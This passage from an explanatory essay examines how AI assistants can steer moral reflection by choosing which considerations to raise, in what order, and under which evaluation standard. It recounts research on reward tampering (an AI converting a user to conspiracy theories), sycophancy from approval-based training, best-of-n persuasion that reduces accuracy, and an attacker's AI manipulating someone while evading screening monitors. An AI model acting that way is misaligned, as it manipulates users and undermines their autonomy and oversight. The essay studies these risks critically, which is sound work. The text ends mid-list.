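Carlsmith doubts that this standard rules out enough. Some influences that seem like brainwashing work only because of their particular content, so nobody could use them to implant a different belief. The standard may also rule out too much. People become attached to the family and town they happen to grow up in and would have become just as attached to others, but few see this as a reason to give up those attachments.

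The standard is more useful for judging an assistant's general method than for judging a single message. In the numerical example, an assistant that may choose any four of the ten considerations can raise the woman's chance of answering yes to 94% or lower it to 6%, even though every consideration is true and relevant. An assistant that must give her two considerations on each side can move that chance only between 23% and 77%. This range is still wide, so requiring equal numbers is a weak safeguard against steering.

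The second Kent study offers some evidence that language models can persuade people in either direction. GPT-4o wrote both the selfish and the altruistic advice, and each moved people in the intended direction. The absurd reasons did not persuade people, which suggests that this influence has limits.

### Endorsement before and after

Carlsmith's example of an influence that depends on its content is a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists. It contains no falsehoods and no direct errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would turn her into an egoist too. She now thinks reading it would be brainwashing, but if she read it, she would think it had shown her a better way to live. The standards discussed so far do not settle which view is right, because she can assess the novel's content, it could not have persuaded her of just anything, and if she is an anti-realist, she has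 no independent truth to check it against.

Her endorsement afterwards would be weak evidence, like the woman's gladness after the film about sick children. Carlsmith points out that someone who could brainwash a person into caring only about paperclips could probably also make that person grateful for it.

People may also approve of an influence because they never noticed it. Scimex's *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?* describes an earlier experiment in which 80% of participants said the advice they read had not affected their answers. But when asked what they would have answered without the advice, participants still leaned towards whatever advice they had read. A designer who asks users whether an assistant unduly influenced them will therefore probably get answers that are too reassuring.

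Endorsing a way of reflecting beforehand avoids these problems but has others. A person may be torn about how she wants to reflect, and Carlsmith suggests that her answer could depend on the weather or what she had for breakfast. Some people would choose badly, picking a way of reflecting that protects their present beliefs from unwelcome facts. And if a process she trusts leads to the conclusion that she should give up something she cherishes, she may reasonably take this as evidence against the process. Her advance approval of a method is one of the attitudes she is reflecting on, and Carlsmith sees no obvious reason why it should take priority over the others.

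One could require her approval both before and after. This would exclude the novel, since the altruist objects in advance. But it would also let a selfish person refuse a book that would make him generous, so it favours whatever values people already have. Protecting existing values may be a sensible default for an assistant acting on its own initiative, but it is less attractive as an account of good reflection, which sometimes changes people in ways they would have resisted.

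### The earlier self and the later self

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, treat the same conflict mathematically. In their opening example, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for junk food. When she later asks it to forget this and order her some, the assistant must decide which request to follow. The problem is worse if the assistant can change what she wants. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn to soothe her worries about her health, because this is easier than getting her to eat vegetables. Alice would then be content with an outcome that would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

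They represent a person's outlook at each moment by a value θ, which determines how she scores what the assistant does. In another example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. This scores −100 under his original outlook, but +100 each time once he has become a conspiracy theorist. If the system maximises the sum of the scores Bob gives at the time, his later enthusiasm outweighs his original objection after three steps, so the best policy is to convert him and keep him converted.

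Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose evaluation should count, and find a problem with each.

| Standard | Whose evaluation counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each moment | It can pay to turn her into someone who is easier to please |
| Final | The person's at the end | The system can shape its own judge |
| Initial | The person's at the start | It can lock in her early views |
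| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the system | It gives up on helping her improve on them |
| Constrained real-time | Hers at each moment, but the system may not alter how her outlook develops | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| Myopic | Hers at the next moment only | Some harmful influence pays off at once, as clickbait does |
| Privileged | One outlook that someone has declared correct | Someone must choose it |
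| Unambiguous desirability | Every outlook she could come to have | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

They note that a common way of training language models resembles the final standard, because people compare replies after reading them. A reply that flatters the rater or hides its weaknesses can therefore get a better score, which may help explain sycophancy. Training an assistant for moral reflection on how satisfied people felt after a conversation would create the same incentive.

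An assistant can follow the initial standard and still change the person's outlook. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that serves his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, turning him into someone who regrets it.

The last standard in the table is their own proposal. It permits an influence only if, judged by every outlook the person could come to have, the result is at least as good as if the system had done nothing. An assistant could still correct her arithmetic or tell her that a charity had closed, but it could not recommend the novel about egoism, because the altruist would object. Many real moral questions involve similar conflicts, so a strict version might leave an assistant with little to say about them. The standard also has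 to define "doing nothing", which is difficult when the person already uses an assistant every day.

Carroll and colleagues doubt there is a single correct answer. They point out that when friends' preferences change, people still manage to help them, often in ways everyone involved finds acceptable, and they hope AI assistants can do the same.

### An adviser who has lived both lives

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that theories of a good life are unworkable if they rely on a fully informed version of the person as an adviser. Such an adviser is meant to settle a disagreement between the person's earlier and later selves because she would know what it is like to be both the altruist and the egoist, and could say which is better.

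The adviser faces a difficulty because she can learn some things about a life only by living it. If she lives the possible lives one after another, the earlier ones affect her experience of the later ones. Someone who remembers thirty years in a large city cannot find out how village life feels to a person who has known nothing else. The adviser might instead forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. But the judgments she made in different lives may then conflict, and she would need a further way to decide which to trust.

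Rosati adds that an adviser who could fully appreciate two very different lives would have no stable personality on which to base a preference between them. Rosati also argues, in Norlin's summary, that even if such an adviser could exist, the actual person might not care what the adviser wanted. Someone who lacks empathy may be unmoved by the wishes of an adviser who has it, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate lover would. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes the intuition behind desire-based theories as a requirement that the ends by which we judge a person's life must not be completely alien to her own. An ideal adviser whose wishes did not move the person would fail this requirement.

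Defenders of the ideal adviser reply that she can be useful without being infallible. People often compare very different lives, and they can prefer a day with a good book to a day of toothache without having lived both. She might also learn how a life feels without adopting its values, as a former smoker can remember the pleasure of smoking without thinking it worthwhile. These replies seem good enough for most comparisons people ask an assistant to help with, but they are weaker for the example of the novel, where the question is whether to become someone with different values.

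### Convergence and indeterminacy

Carlsmith raises a further problem that remains even if a fully informed adviser is possible. A person could become fully informed in many ways, and her final values may depend on how she does it. She might end up with different values if she read a certain book before a certain experience rather than after it, even if she eventually read and experienced everything. This path dependence is familiar from ordinary life, where a chance friendship can determine which books someone reads and whose company she keeps.

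Two people who agree on every fact can still disagree about how much to trust a simple principle when it conflicts with a strong intuition about a case. Reflective equilibrium does not specify how much weight the woman should give to the principle and the intuition, so she may be able to reach more than one equilibrium.

One response is to hope that all sensible ways of reflecting lead to roughly the same conclusion, so that an assistant's choices mainly affect how quickly a person reaches it. Nobody knows whether this is true. Acting on that hope is also risky for someone with firm convictions, because if the conclusions differ, she may give up something that matters to her for a fairly arbitrary result.

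Carlsmith's other option is to tolerate some indeterminacy. There is no exact number of hairs at which a man becomes bald, but some men are clearly bald. Likewise, the woman's possible idealised selves may disagree about the tenth but agree on much else. In one of his examples, hardly any of them would devote their lives to eating bricks, so it would be a mistake for her to do so.

One workable standard is that an assistant's influence counts against a person's conclusion if few other careful ways of reflecting would have led to it. If the conclusion is one of several that many careful ways of reflecting lead to, the influence counts against it much less, although the person may still want to know that they could have reached a different one. Applying this standard requires deciding which ways of reflecting are careful, and people with different values may decide differently. But they can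 often agree that hearing only one side is not careful, even if they disagree about other cases.

Carlsmith concludes that a person should treat her idealised selves as advisers rather than authorities. What she would think under better conditions is one more fact for her to consider, and at some points she may have to choose her values rather than discover them. On this view, an assistant can do harm by presenting its summary of her views as what she "really" values, since she may think something is settled when she still has to decide it.

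### Whether an AI could recognise a steered conversation

These standards are hard to apply in the middle of a conversation, so a person might want an AI system to apply them for her. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, discussed whether one could. Dai imagined an attacker who has an AI talk to Christiano in the attacker's name, perhaps for a long time, to get him to believe and spread some moral theory. The AI tries not to alert the systems that screen Christiano's messages, and everything it writes looks like part of a normal conversation about ethics.

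Dai considered a screening system that learns what he would naturally say and flags anything unusual as a sign that someone has manipulated him. The system would also have to predict how he would naturally change his mind. If it predicted this badly, his AI might warn him that voicing an unexpected moral view would lead other people's systems to flag him. People would then hold back new ideas, and moral progress would depend on which ideas the systems let through.

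Christiano preferred to look at the likely effects of a message instead of judging the speaker. He argued that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as producing one. The argument is clearest if the attacker's AI generates many plausible messages and sends the one it predicts will work best. An equally capable defending AI can make the same prediction about that message and warn its user.

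Christiano also described a simple case in which a person's AI acts on its best guess about the judgment the person would reach after idealised deliberation. An attacker sends a message that shifts the judgment the person actually reaches. If the AI has all the information the attacker has, the attacker cannot predict which way the AI's guess will move, because the guess already accounts for any shift the AI could foresee. The AI will treat the person's actual judgment as weaker evidence of what they would conclude after idealised deliberation. This protects the decisions the AI makes for the person, but the person's own opinion has still changed. Christiano acknowledged other complications, including that nobody has defined the idealised deliberation.

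Parity is also a demanding assumption for someone using a single assistant. If that assistant is steering her, she needs a second system that is about as capable and does not share its leanings.

In the numerical example, an honest assistant picks four of the ten considerations at random, which gives the woman a 50% chance of saying yes on average. A manipulative one draws five such sets and shows her the one most favourable to giving, which raises her average chance to 76%. The honest assistant could have shown her any of these sets, so a single conversation is weak evidence of manipulation. Over ten conversations about similar questions, the manipulative assistant has a 63% chance of showing a favourable set every time, while the honest one has a chance of about 1 in 2,300. Christiano similarly expected a defender to notice after a few instances that the errors kept pushing in the same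 direction.

But the defender in this example knows that the ten considerations balance. Dai worried that an attack might rely on a philosophical error that neither the person nor his AI could detect, because nobody knows which kinds of reasoning are reliable in philosophy. Christiano agreed that his argument becomes fuzzier when the defender cannot tell deliberation from manipulation, but he thought it mostly survives. He also saw that deliberation is probably something people do together, so a person often has to rely on what others tell him. A defender may then see that a message favours a conclusion without knowing whether an honest conversation would have favoured it too. If the considerations in favour of giving are stronger, an honest assistant will also keep producing sets that favour giving.

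## Choosing which considerations to raise

An assistant that can give the woman four of her ten considerations has 210 sets to choose from. If she heard all ten considerations, her chance of concluding that she must give a tenth would be 50%. Only 16 of the sets leave it there, and about two thirds move it by more than ten percentage points. The chance ranges from 6%, when she hears only the four strongest considerations against giving, to 94%, when she hears only the four strongest for it. Those four are the lives saved, the drowning child, her high income and the comfortable givers, and their weights add up to 2.8.

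Requiring two considerations on each side still leaves a range of 23% to 77%, because the assistant can choose the two strongest on one side and the two weakest on the other. For example, it could raise the lives saved (1.0) and the drowning child (0.8) on one side, and the aid that fails (−0.4) and the people she respects (−0.2) on the other. S is then 1.2, although the reply looks balanced. If the assistant also had to include the strongest consideration on each side, the range would shrink to 35% to 65%, but someone would have to decide which considerations those were.

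More time would reduce the assistant's influence but not remove it. If she could hear eight of the ten considerations, an assistant that favoured giving would leave out only her mother's care and the worry that the argument demands far more, and the chance that she says yes would still be 86%. If she heard nine, with only her mother's care left out, the chance would be 73%.

In these calculations, the woman takes what she hears at face value. A warier person would wonder why the assistant chose those four, and economists have worked out how much that wariness could protect her.

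### A judge who knows what the prosecutor wants

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, ask whether someone can benefit from choosing what a perfectly rational person learns, even when that person knows what they are doing. In their example, a prosecutor wants convictions regardless of guilt, while a judge wants to convict only the guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but must report the full results honestly.

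Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty. Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because each defendant is probably innocent. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30. The prosecutor gets the most convictions from an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows this, so she considers each of these 60 as likely to be guilty as innocent, and convicts them all. She acquits the other 40, who are certainly innocent.

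She now decides 70 of the 100 cases correctly, the same number as she would have with no investigation, so only the prosecutor benefits from the evidence.

The prosecutor can make the judge's belief in a defendant's guilt reach the point of conviction more often, but he cannot raise its average, which is still 30% (it is 50% in 60% of cases and zero in the rest). This helps him because her decision is all or nothing. If she instead set sentences in proportion to the probability of guilt, and he cared only about their total length, he would gain nothing by choosing what to investigate. Similarly, a rational person who must choose between giving a tenth and giving nothing is easier to exploit than one who gives more the more convinced she is.

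The example applies most easily to the factual parts of a moral question. Suppose the woman will give to a charity if she thinks it has at least a 50% chance of doing good, and she believes that 30% of charities do good. An assistant trying to get her to give could offer to check whether a charity has ever published a favourable evaluation. If all the good charities and three in seven of the others have published one, then 60% of charities will pass the check, and half of those do good. She will therefore give 60% of the time, even if she knows why the assistant chose that check.

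Other parts of the model fit a moral conversation less well.

| Assumption | Fit with a moral conversation |
|---|---|
| The persuader reports results truthfully | Good, if the assistant says nothing false |
| He commits himself to an investigation before he knows the result | Fairly good, since a developer can fix a rule for choosing considerations before any conversation starts |
| The judge knows which investigation he chose | Poor, since users rarely know how an assistant chooses what to raise |
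| Both start with the same probabilities | Poor, since people often disagree at the outset |
| The question has an answer that evidence can reveal | Good for facts, disputed for values |
| The judge draws every conclusion that her information supports | Poor |

*Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, by Alonso and Câmara, extends the model to people who start from different beliefs. The last assumption, that the judge is perfectly rational, is harder to relax. A perfectly rational judge learns from evidence but never from an argument, because she has already worked out everything that follows from her beliefs. The drowning child example would teach her nothing. Real people often miss conflicts among their own beliefs, so an assistant can influence them by choosing which conflicts to point out, and the model leaves out this kind of influence.

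Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other way of communicating with the same rational judge could get the prosecutor convictions in more than 60% of cases. The woman in the numerical example lacks this protection because she never allows for how the assistant picks its considerations. If it always picks the four most favourable, it raises her chance of answering yes from 50% to 94% in every conversation.

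### When silence gives the sender away

An older result, from *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981), is more encouraging. It concerns a salesman who may withhold facts about his product but cannot misstate them. If the buyer can tell when he is withholding something, she should assume it is bad. Sellers of the best goods will then prove their quality. A silent seller must have something less than the best, so sellers of the second-best goods also do better by disclosing, and the same reasoning applies to each lower quality. In the end the salesman discloses everything that matters to the buyer's decision.

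Milgrom also considers a buyer who, much like the woman, can take in only some of the facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, so the buyer concludes that the rest are no more favourable than the weakest fact she has heard. The woman can reason in the same way if she knows that the assistant favours giving. The weakest of the four considerations it gave her has a weight of 0.4, so the other six must lie between −1 and 0.4. If she thinks all weights in that range are equally likely, she will expect the six to average −0.3 and total −1.8. Adding this to the 2.8 she heard leaves 1.0, which lowers the chance of a yes from 94% to 73%. The six actually total −2.8, so she has corrected too little this time, but over many questions such corrections would be right on average if her guess about the spread of weights was right.

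To make this correction, she has to know roughly how many considerations there are, how much they tend to matter, and which answer the assistant favours. People who bring a moral question to an assistant often know none of these.

She also can't infer anything from the assistant's silence about a consideration that has never occurred to her. The man whose colleague padded expenses had no reason to wonder why the assistant never suggested talking to the colleague privately. *Disclosure under Unawareness* (Li and Schipper, 2025) tested this idea with 804 participants at universities in the United States and China. Pairs played 15 rounds of a selling game in which goods varied only in quality. In the last round, the goods also had a feature that could make them less valuable. In some sessions both players learned about the feature beforehand, and in others only the seller did. When the good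 was of the worst kind, pairs reached the full-disclosure outcome 53% of the time if both players knew about the feature, and 27% of the time if only the seller did.

This fits the theory, but the theory gives a different reason for it. About 70% of the sellers who could have kept quiet about the feature mentioned it. Most of the buyers then bought the wrong amount, apparently because the information confused them. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about deliberate silence, but it suggests that a consideration someone has never thought of may need more explanation than a familiar one.

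People often trust a sender too much, even when they know what the sender could have told them. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* cites an experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin in which senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the unfavourable, and receivers were not suspicious enough when information was withheld. The paper also suggests that withholding is easier to notice when the sender has several facts to disclose, because the receiver is likely to see some of them but not others.

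A reply that gives considerations on both sides is also not good evidence that the assistant isn't aiming for a particular conclusion. Dziuda (2011), in *Strategic argumentation*, analyses a possibly biased expert who can prove each argument he gives but cannot prove that he has given them all. In the working-paper version, where the decision maker knows neither how many arguments exist nor what the expert prefers, a biased expert always includes some arguments against the option he wants.

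An assistant could help users notice what it has left out by saying how many considerations it omitted and naming each in a few words. A user might see "your mother's future care" on the list and realise that it matters more to her than anything the assistant discussed. This helps only if the list is honest and reasonably complete. A second informed party could add what the first omitted, which is part of the case for using assistants that argue opposing sides.

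### Assistants that argue from one moral theory

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, tested what happens when an assistant argues from a single moral theory. They made two versions of GPT-4o, one that reasoned from duties and one that was utilitarian. The first treated some acts as wrong even if they do more good than harm, while the second judged acts by their effect on overall well-being.

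Participants judged 20 dilemmas about harmful acts. In ten, the harm would produce the better overall result, so duty-based and utilitarian reasoning conflict. In the other ten, a similar harm would achieve too little to justify it, so it is wrong under both. Comparing a person's answers to the two sets gives separate scores for duty-based and utilitarian thinking, so one can rise without the other falling.

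In the first experiment, 124 people judged the dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each one with an assistant before judging it again, and two weeks after that they judged all the dilemmas alone again.

| Assistant | Score | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty-based | Duty | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Duty-based | Utilitarian | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Utilitarian | Duty | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
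| Utilitarian | Utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

The standard deviation of these scores was about 0.8 before the conversations, so each assistant raised the score for its own theory by roughly one standard deviation. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in duty scores and 0.98 in utilitarian scores. Two weeks later, these gaps had narrowed to 0.53 and 0.73, and participants had kept about 72% of the rise in duty scores and 81% of the rise in utilitarian scores.

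The second experiment, with 274 Americans, added a group that judged the dilemmas without AI. Compared with this group, people who talked to the duty-based assistant had duty scores 0.77 standard deviations higher and utilitarian scores 0.75 lower. The utilitarian assistant raised utilitarian scores by 0.67 and had no detectable effect on duty scores.

Participants then rated 11 policies on a seven-point scale, including abortion rights, compulsory vaccination, a ban on most private gun ownership and the torture of terrorists. The researchers had not asked the assistants to discuss any of these policies. Lyu and colleagues estimate that, by raising duty scores, the duty-based assistant reduced agreement with ten policies by 0.2 to 0.5 points and reduced willingness to vote for all 11. They found no such effect of the utilitarian assistant on any policy.

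These policies do not all belong to one political side. The researchers suggest that people who think in terms of duties are wary of actively supporting something that may be wrong, and so prefer to leave things as they are, which in this study meant not adopting the policies, since all of them were new. Utilitarians, by contrast, can disagree about what a policy's consequences will be.

The policy estimates are less certain than the changes in the scores. They depend on the assumption that higher duty scores cause people to oppose the policies, but the experiment randomised only which assistant, if any, people talked to. Participants also judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so the changes may have persisted after two weeks simply because people remembered their answers, rather than because their outlook had changed. Lyu and colleagues, however, consider two weeks long enough to limit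 this.

The study cannot show how much an ordinary assistant influences people, because the researchers built both assistants to argue one side and gave nobody a balanced one. It also cannot isolate the effect of choosing which considerations to raise, because the assistants also chose their wording and answered objections, and participants may partly have been deferring to a view they could easily recognise. Still, the conversations shifted people's judgments of dilemmas in whichever direction the researchers had chosen, so a designer who builds a moral theory into an assistant cannot assume that it will affect only the assistant's behaviour.

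### More claims, more persuasion

Larger experiments on political opinions give a better idea of what makes an assistant's arguments persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports on experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. The models argued for a set position using one of eight randomly assigned strategies.

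Models were most persuasive when told to concentrate on facts and evidence. This instruction moved people 10.6 points on a 100-point scale of agreement, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Moral reframing, or presenting a position in terms of the listener's own moral values, was less persuasive than the plain instruction. Tailoring the conversation to a person's background and stated views added less than half a point on average, though an assistant that someone has used for years would have much more information about them.

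The researchers also counted the factual claims in the conversations. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and differences in the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across the conditions they tested. The most persuasive models became less accurate when told to concentrate on facts. For a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under others. But the false claims were probably a by-product, since telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive.

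*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, compared newer models with skilled people. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared in advance. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it.

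The follow-up offers three possible explanations for the effect of the number of claims. Each claim might persuade a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular listener, or people might take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. The data do not distinguish between these explanations, which have different implications for design. If longer lists help people find the arguments that matter to them, an assistant should perhaps raise more considerations. If people judge a case by the number of arguments, an assistant that gives six minor points on one side and two major ones on the other may mislead them. Participants were also poor at noticing errors. The share of a speaker's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the speaker had made things up.

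In one of the follow-up's experiments, which comes close to the woman's question, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who first talked to Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to give concrete facts about what donations achieve, gave about 21 pence more than people who had an unrelated conversation. Professional fundraisers raised giving by about 7 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered a new chance to donate and could no longer detect either effect. Changes in political opinion also faded, from 12.9 points just after talking to the AI to 1.9 points five to ten months later.

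In both studies the AI was trying to persuade people who had not come to it for help. People who consult an assistant because they are undecided might be easier to influence, though those who reflect for weeks will also hear from other sources. The fading is less reassuring when people act on their conclusions the same evening or talk to the same assistant every day.

### Rules for choosing

A designer who does not want to steer anyone still needs a rule for choosing which considerations to raise. The table applies four plausible rules to the woman's question, on the assumption that people who write about charity mostly discuss the lives saved, the drowning child, how much the argument requires of people and whether aid works.

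| Rule | What she hears | S | Chance of a yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | The lives saved (1.0), her mother's care (−1.0), the drowning child (0.8), the worry that the argument demands far more (−0.8) | 0 | 50% |
| Most often cited | The lives saved (1.0), the drowning child (0.8), the worry that the argument demands far more (−0.8), the aid that fails (−0.4) | 0.6 | 65% |
| Most relevant to her principles, if she has said that family comes first | Her mother's care (−1.0), the worry that the argument demands far more (−0.8), her lack of responsibility for the poverty (−0.6), the comfortable givers (0.4) | −2.0 | 12% |
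| Most relevant to her principles, if she has said that suffering matters wherever it happens | The lives saved (1.0), the drowning child (0.8), her high income (0.6), the aid that fails (−0.4) | 2.0 | 88% |
| Most likely to change her mind, if she has thought only of her mother's care and the people she respects | Those two (−1.2 together), then the lives saved (1.0) and the drowning child (0.8) | 0.6 | 65% |

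Choosing the strongest considerations works perfectly here only because the two sides mirror each other. Suppose instead that the case for giving had two considerations with a weight of 1.0 each, and the case against had five with a weight of −0.4 each. Hearing all seven would still leave her at 50%, but hearing only the four strongest would take her to 77%. The rule therefore favours positions that rest on a few powerful arguments over those that rest on many modest ones. The assistant also has to estimate strength. If it judges strength by what moves people, it may prefer a vivid consideration to a good one. If it relies on its own judgment of the arguments, any bias in that judgment will affect the selection.

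A rule of raising the most often cited considerations is easier for an outsider to check, since anyone can count how often an argument appears in a body of writing. But the rule favours views that many people have written about and leaves out considerations specific to the user. In this woman's case, it would leave out her mother's care, which is the strongest consideration against giving.

The woman can readily assess considerations that connect with her own principles. But she may believe both that family comes first and that suffering matters wherever it happens. Her chance of saying yes is then 12% or 88%, depending on which principle she happened to mention or the assistant's questions brought out. Choosing considerations this way also risks creating an echo chamber, as does any assistant that works from the user's own principles.

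Raising whatever is most likely to change a person's mind pushes people away from wherever they start. It takes the woman from 23% to 65%. A man with the same ten considerations who had thought only of the lives saved and the tithing traditions would start at 77%. Under the same rule, the assistant would raise her two strongest objections, which would take him to 35%. The two would swap sides without either having heard a balanced case. Someone who suspects herself of making excuses may want this, but it is a poor default for a person whose view is already well considered.

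A developer might apply this last rule by training a model to predict which replies change people's minds, but those replies don't necessarily give people good reasons to change them. Hackenburg and colleagues used a similar method in their 2025 experiments, though always to argue for a set position. At each turn their system generated at least 12 possible replies and sent the one it predicted would be most persuasive. With open-source models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

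A designer can combine rules. The assistant might always raise any consideration that could settle the question alone, such as whether the woman holds the money in trust, and choose the rest by another rule or at random. The assistant can also tell her which rule it uses. If she knows that it raises the considerations people cite most often, she has a reason to ask what is unusual about her case, and she may think of her mother.

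## Choosing the order

Once an assistant has chosen four considerations for the woman, it can present them in 24 orders. The numerical example doesn't account for order, but people often give more weight to whatever they heard last. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports that people who judged conflicting evidence showed this tendency, and more strongly when the pieces were further apart. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (Troop and Lagnado, 2025) reports that most research on the order of evidence in court found the same tendency, although some studies found that people gave more weight to what came first.

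Suppose the last consideration the woman hears counts 1.5 times as much as usual. The assistant presents the two strongest considerations on each side, which would normally leave her with a 50% chance of concluding that she must give a tenth. That chance falls to 38% (S = −0.5) if the assistant ends with her mother's care, and rises to 62% if it ends with the lives saved.

Order can affect more than what is freshest in her mind. Judging one case may change how she judges the next, and accepting one claim may leave her unable to accept another without contradicting herself.

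### How one case affects the next

The best-known experiments use the trolley problem. A runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In the version called Switch, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Push, she can stop it only by pushing a man into its path, which will kill him. Most people accept diverting the boxcar but not pushing the man.

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave pairs of cases like these to professional philosophers and two comparison groups, and varied which case came first. The table shows the share of each group that rated the two actions as equally good or bad.

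| Group | Switch first | Push first |
|---|---|---|
| Professional philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Those with a philosophy PhD and a background in ethics | 50% | 75% |
| Other academics | 55% | 71% |
| People outside universities | 53% | 68% |

The order mainly changed opinions about the switch. People who saw Push first tended to condemn pushing the man and then to judge the switch almost as harshly. Those who saw Switch first tended to approve of it, but they still condemned pushing the man. Other pairs of cases, such as snatching a drowning person's life vest and failing to offer him one, produced similar results.

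The order of the cases also seemed to affect the principles philosophers endorsed afterwards. The doctrine of double effect holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming someone as a side effect of pursuing that end. This would explain why pushing the man is worse than diverting the boxcar. Of the philosophers who saw Switch first, 62% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first. If this result is reliable, an assistant that chooses the order of two examples can influence which principle a person applies to her next question.

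A larger experiment in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015) confirmed the effect on cases but not on the doctrine. It involved 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, a shift from slightly good to slightly bad. Push moved only from 5.5 to 5.2. But 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing it second, a difference small enough to be chance. Only 66 philosophers took the version most like the original experiment, too few to show whether the earlier result was due to chance.

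The researchers also told half of the participants to reflect on arguments for both sides and on other ways of describing the case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others and were more likely to rate the two cases differently, but the order influenced them just as much. The order also influenced philosophers who already knew the trolley problem, those who considered themselves experts on it, and those who said they had a stable opinion. Ethics professors, if anything, shifted more than other philosophers, though this may be due to chance.

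One explanation, which *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation* calls the transfer effect, is that people carry a moral principle over from one case to the next. This would make their judgment of a case more like their judgment of the one before it. Troop and Lagnado found that the opposite can also happen.

In the first study, 199 people decided as judges whether a hospital patient could lawfully end his life there so that others could receive his organs. When the patient had multiple sclerosis, 62% of those who saw his case first allowed it, compared with 39% of those who had just considered the same request from a patient with depression. In the second study, participants read about starving sailors who had killed and eaten one of their crew, and rated how reasonable the sailors' legal defence was from 0 to 100. The defence of a crew that killed its sleeping apprentice scored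 52 when people judged it first, but 36 after they had judged a crew that drew lots. Comparison with the fairer method apparently made killing the apprentice look worse. An assistant's designer may therefore know that an example will influence people without knowing in which direction.

In the study of the sailors, 61% of participants said that the first case had not affected their answer to the second. Another study tested whether hearing about a fairer method has the same effect as judging a case that involves one. Of the participants who read a prosecutor's speech about a real whaling crew that had drawn lots, 68% convicted the men who killed the apprentice, compared with 63% of those who read a neutral speech. The difference may well be due to chance. Judging a case may influence people more than hearing about it does. If so, an assistant should be especially careful about the order of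 the examples it asks a person to judge. But the speech may have been a weak test, since only 37% of its readers later mentioned a fairer method as something the accused could have done.

### Whether the effect is learning

An order effect is not always a mistake. Someone who judges the switch more harshly after thinking about Push may have realised that she objects to killing more strongly than she thought. In *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, Horne and Livengood (2017) distinguish "updating effects", which appear while people are still working through the cases, from "genuine ordering effects", which appear when people answer after seeing everything. They argue that an updating effect alone gives no reason to distrust a judgment. Perception and memory are also sensitive to order, so distrusting everything that order affects would leave people with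 very little to trust.

Participants in the trolley experiments rated each case as they reached it. Someone who approved of the switch and then read Push did not go back to her first rating. If she would have lowered it after seeing both cases, she would have reached the same final opinion in either order, and the order effect would have been only temporary.

Learning is a less convincing explanation of the order effect in philosophers. Most of them already knew the trolley problem, so the second case could hardly have taught them much, yet order influenced them about as much as anyone else. The 2012 result about the doctrine of double effect also counts as an ordering effect by Horne and Livengood's definition, because the philosophers had seen all the cases before they answered. However, the 2015 experiment did not reproduce this result.

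Probability theory offers a clearer standard for factual evidence, which is that the same evidence should lead to the same belief, whatever order it arrives in. Sarnoff (2025), in *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, describes this order independence as a consequence of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs. But *Order Effects in Bayesian Updates* presents a model in which people follow Bayes' rule and order still matters, because each question prompts them to reflect on what they believe. Moral questions from an assistant might have a similar effect. If it asks the woman about the drowning child first, she may discover a conviction that she then brings to the question about the tenth.

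For her purposes, the important question is whether the effect lasts once she has heard everything. If it does, her conclusion is path dependent.

### Keeping what she has already accepted

Earlier answers can constrain a person even if they do not change how she sees later cases. Consider the conflict about the coat again:

1. She must ruin a good coat to save a child who is drowning in front of her.
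2. She may buy such a coat instead of spending the money on saving a distant child.
3. No morally relevant difference separates the two cases.

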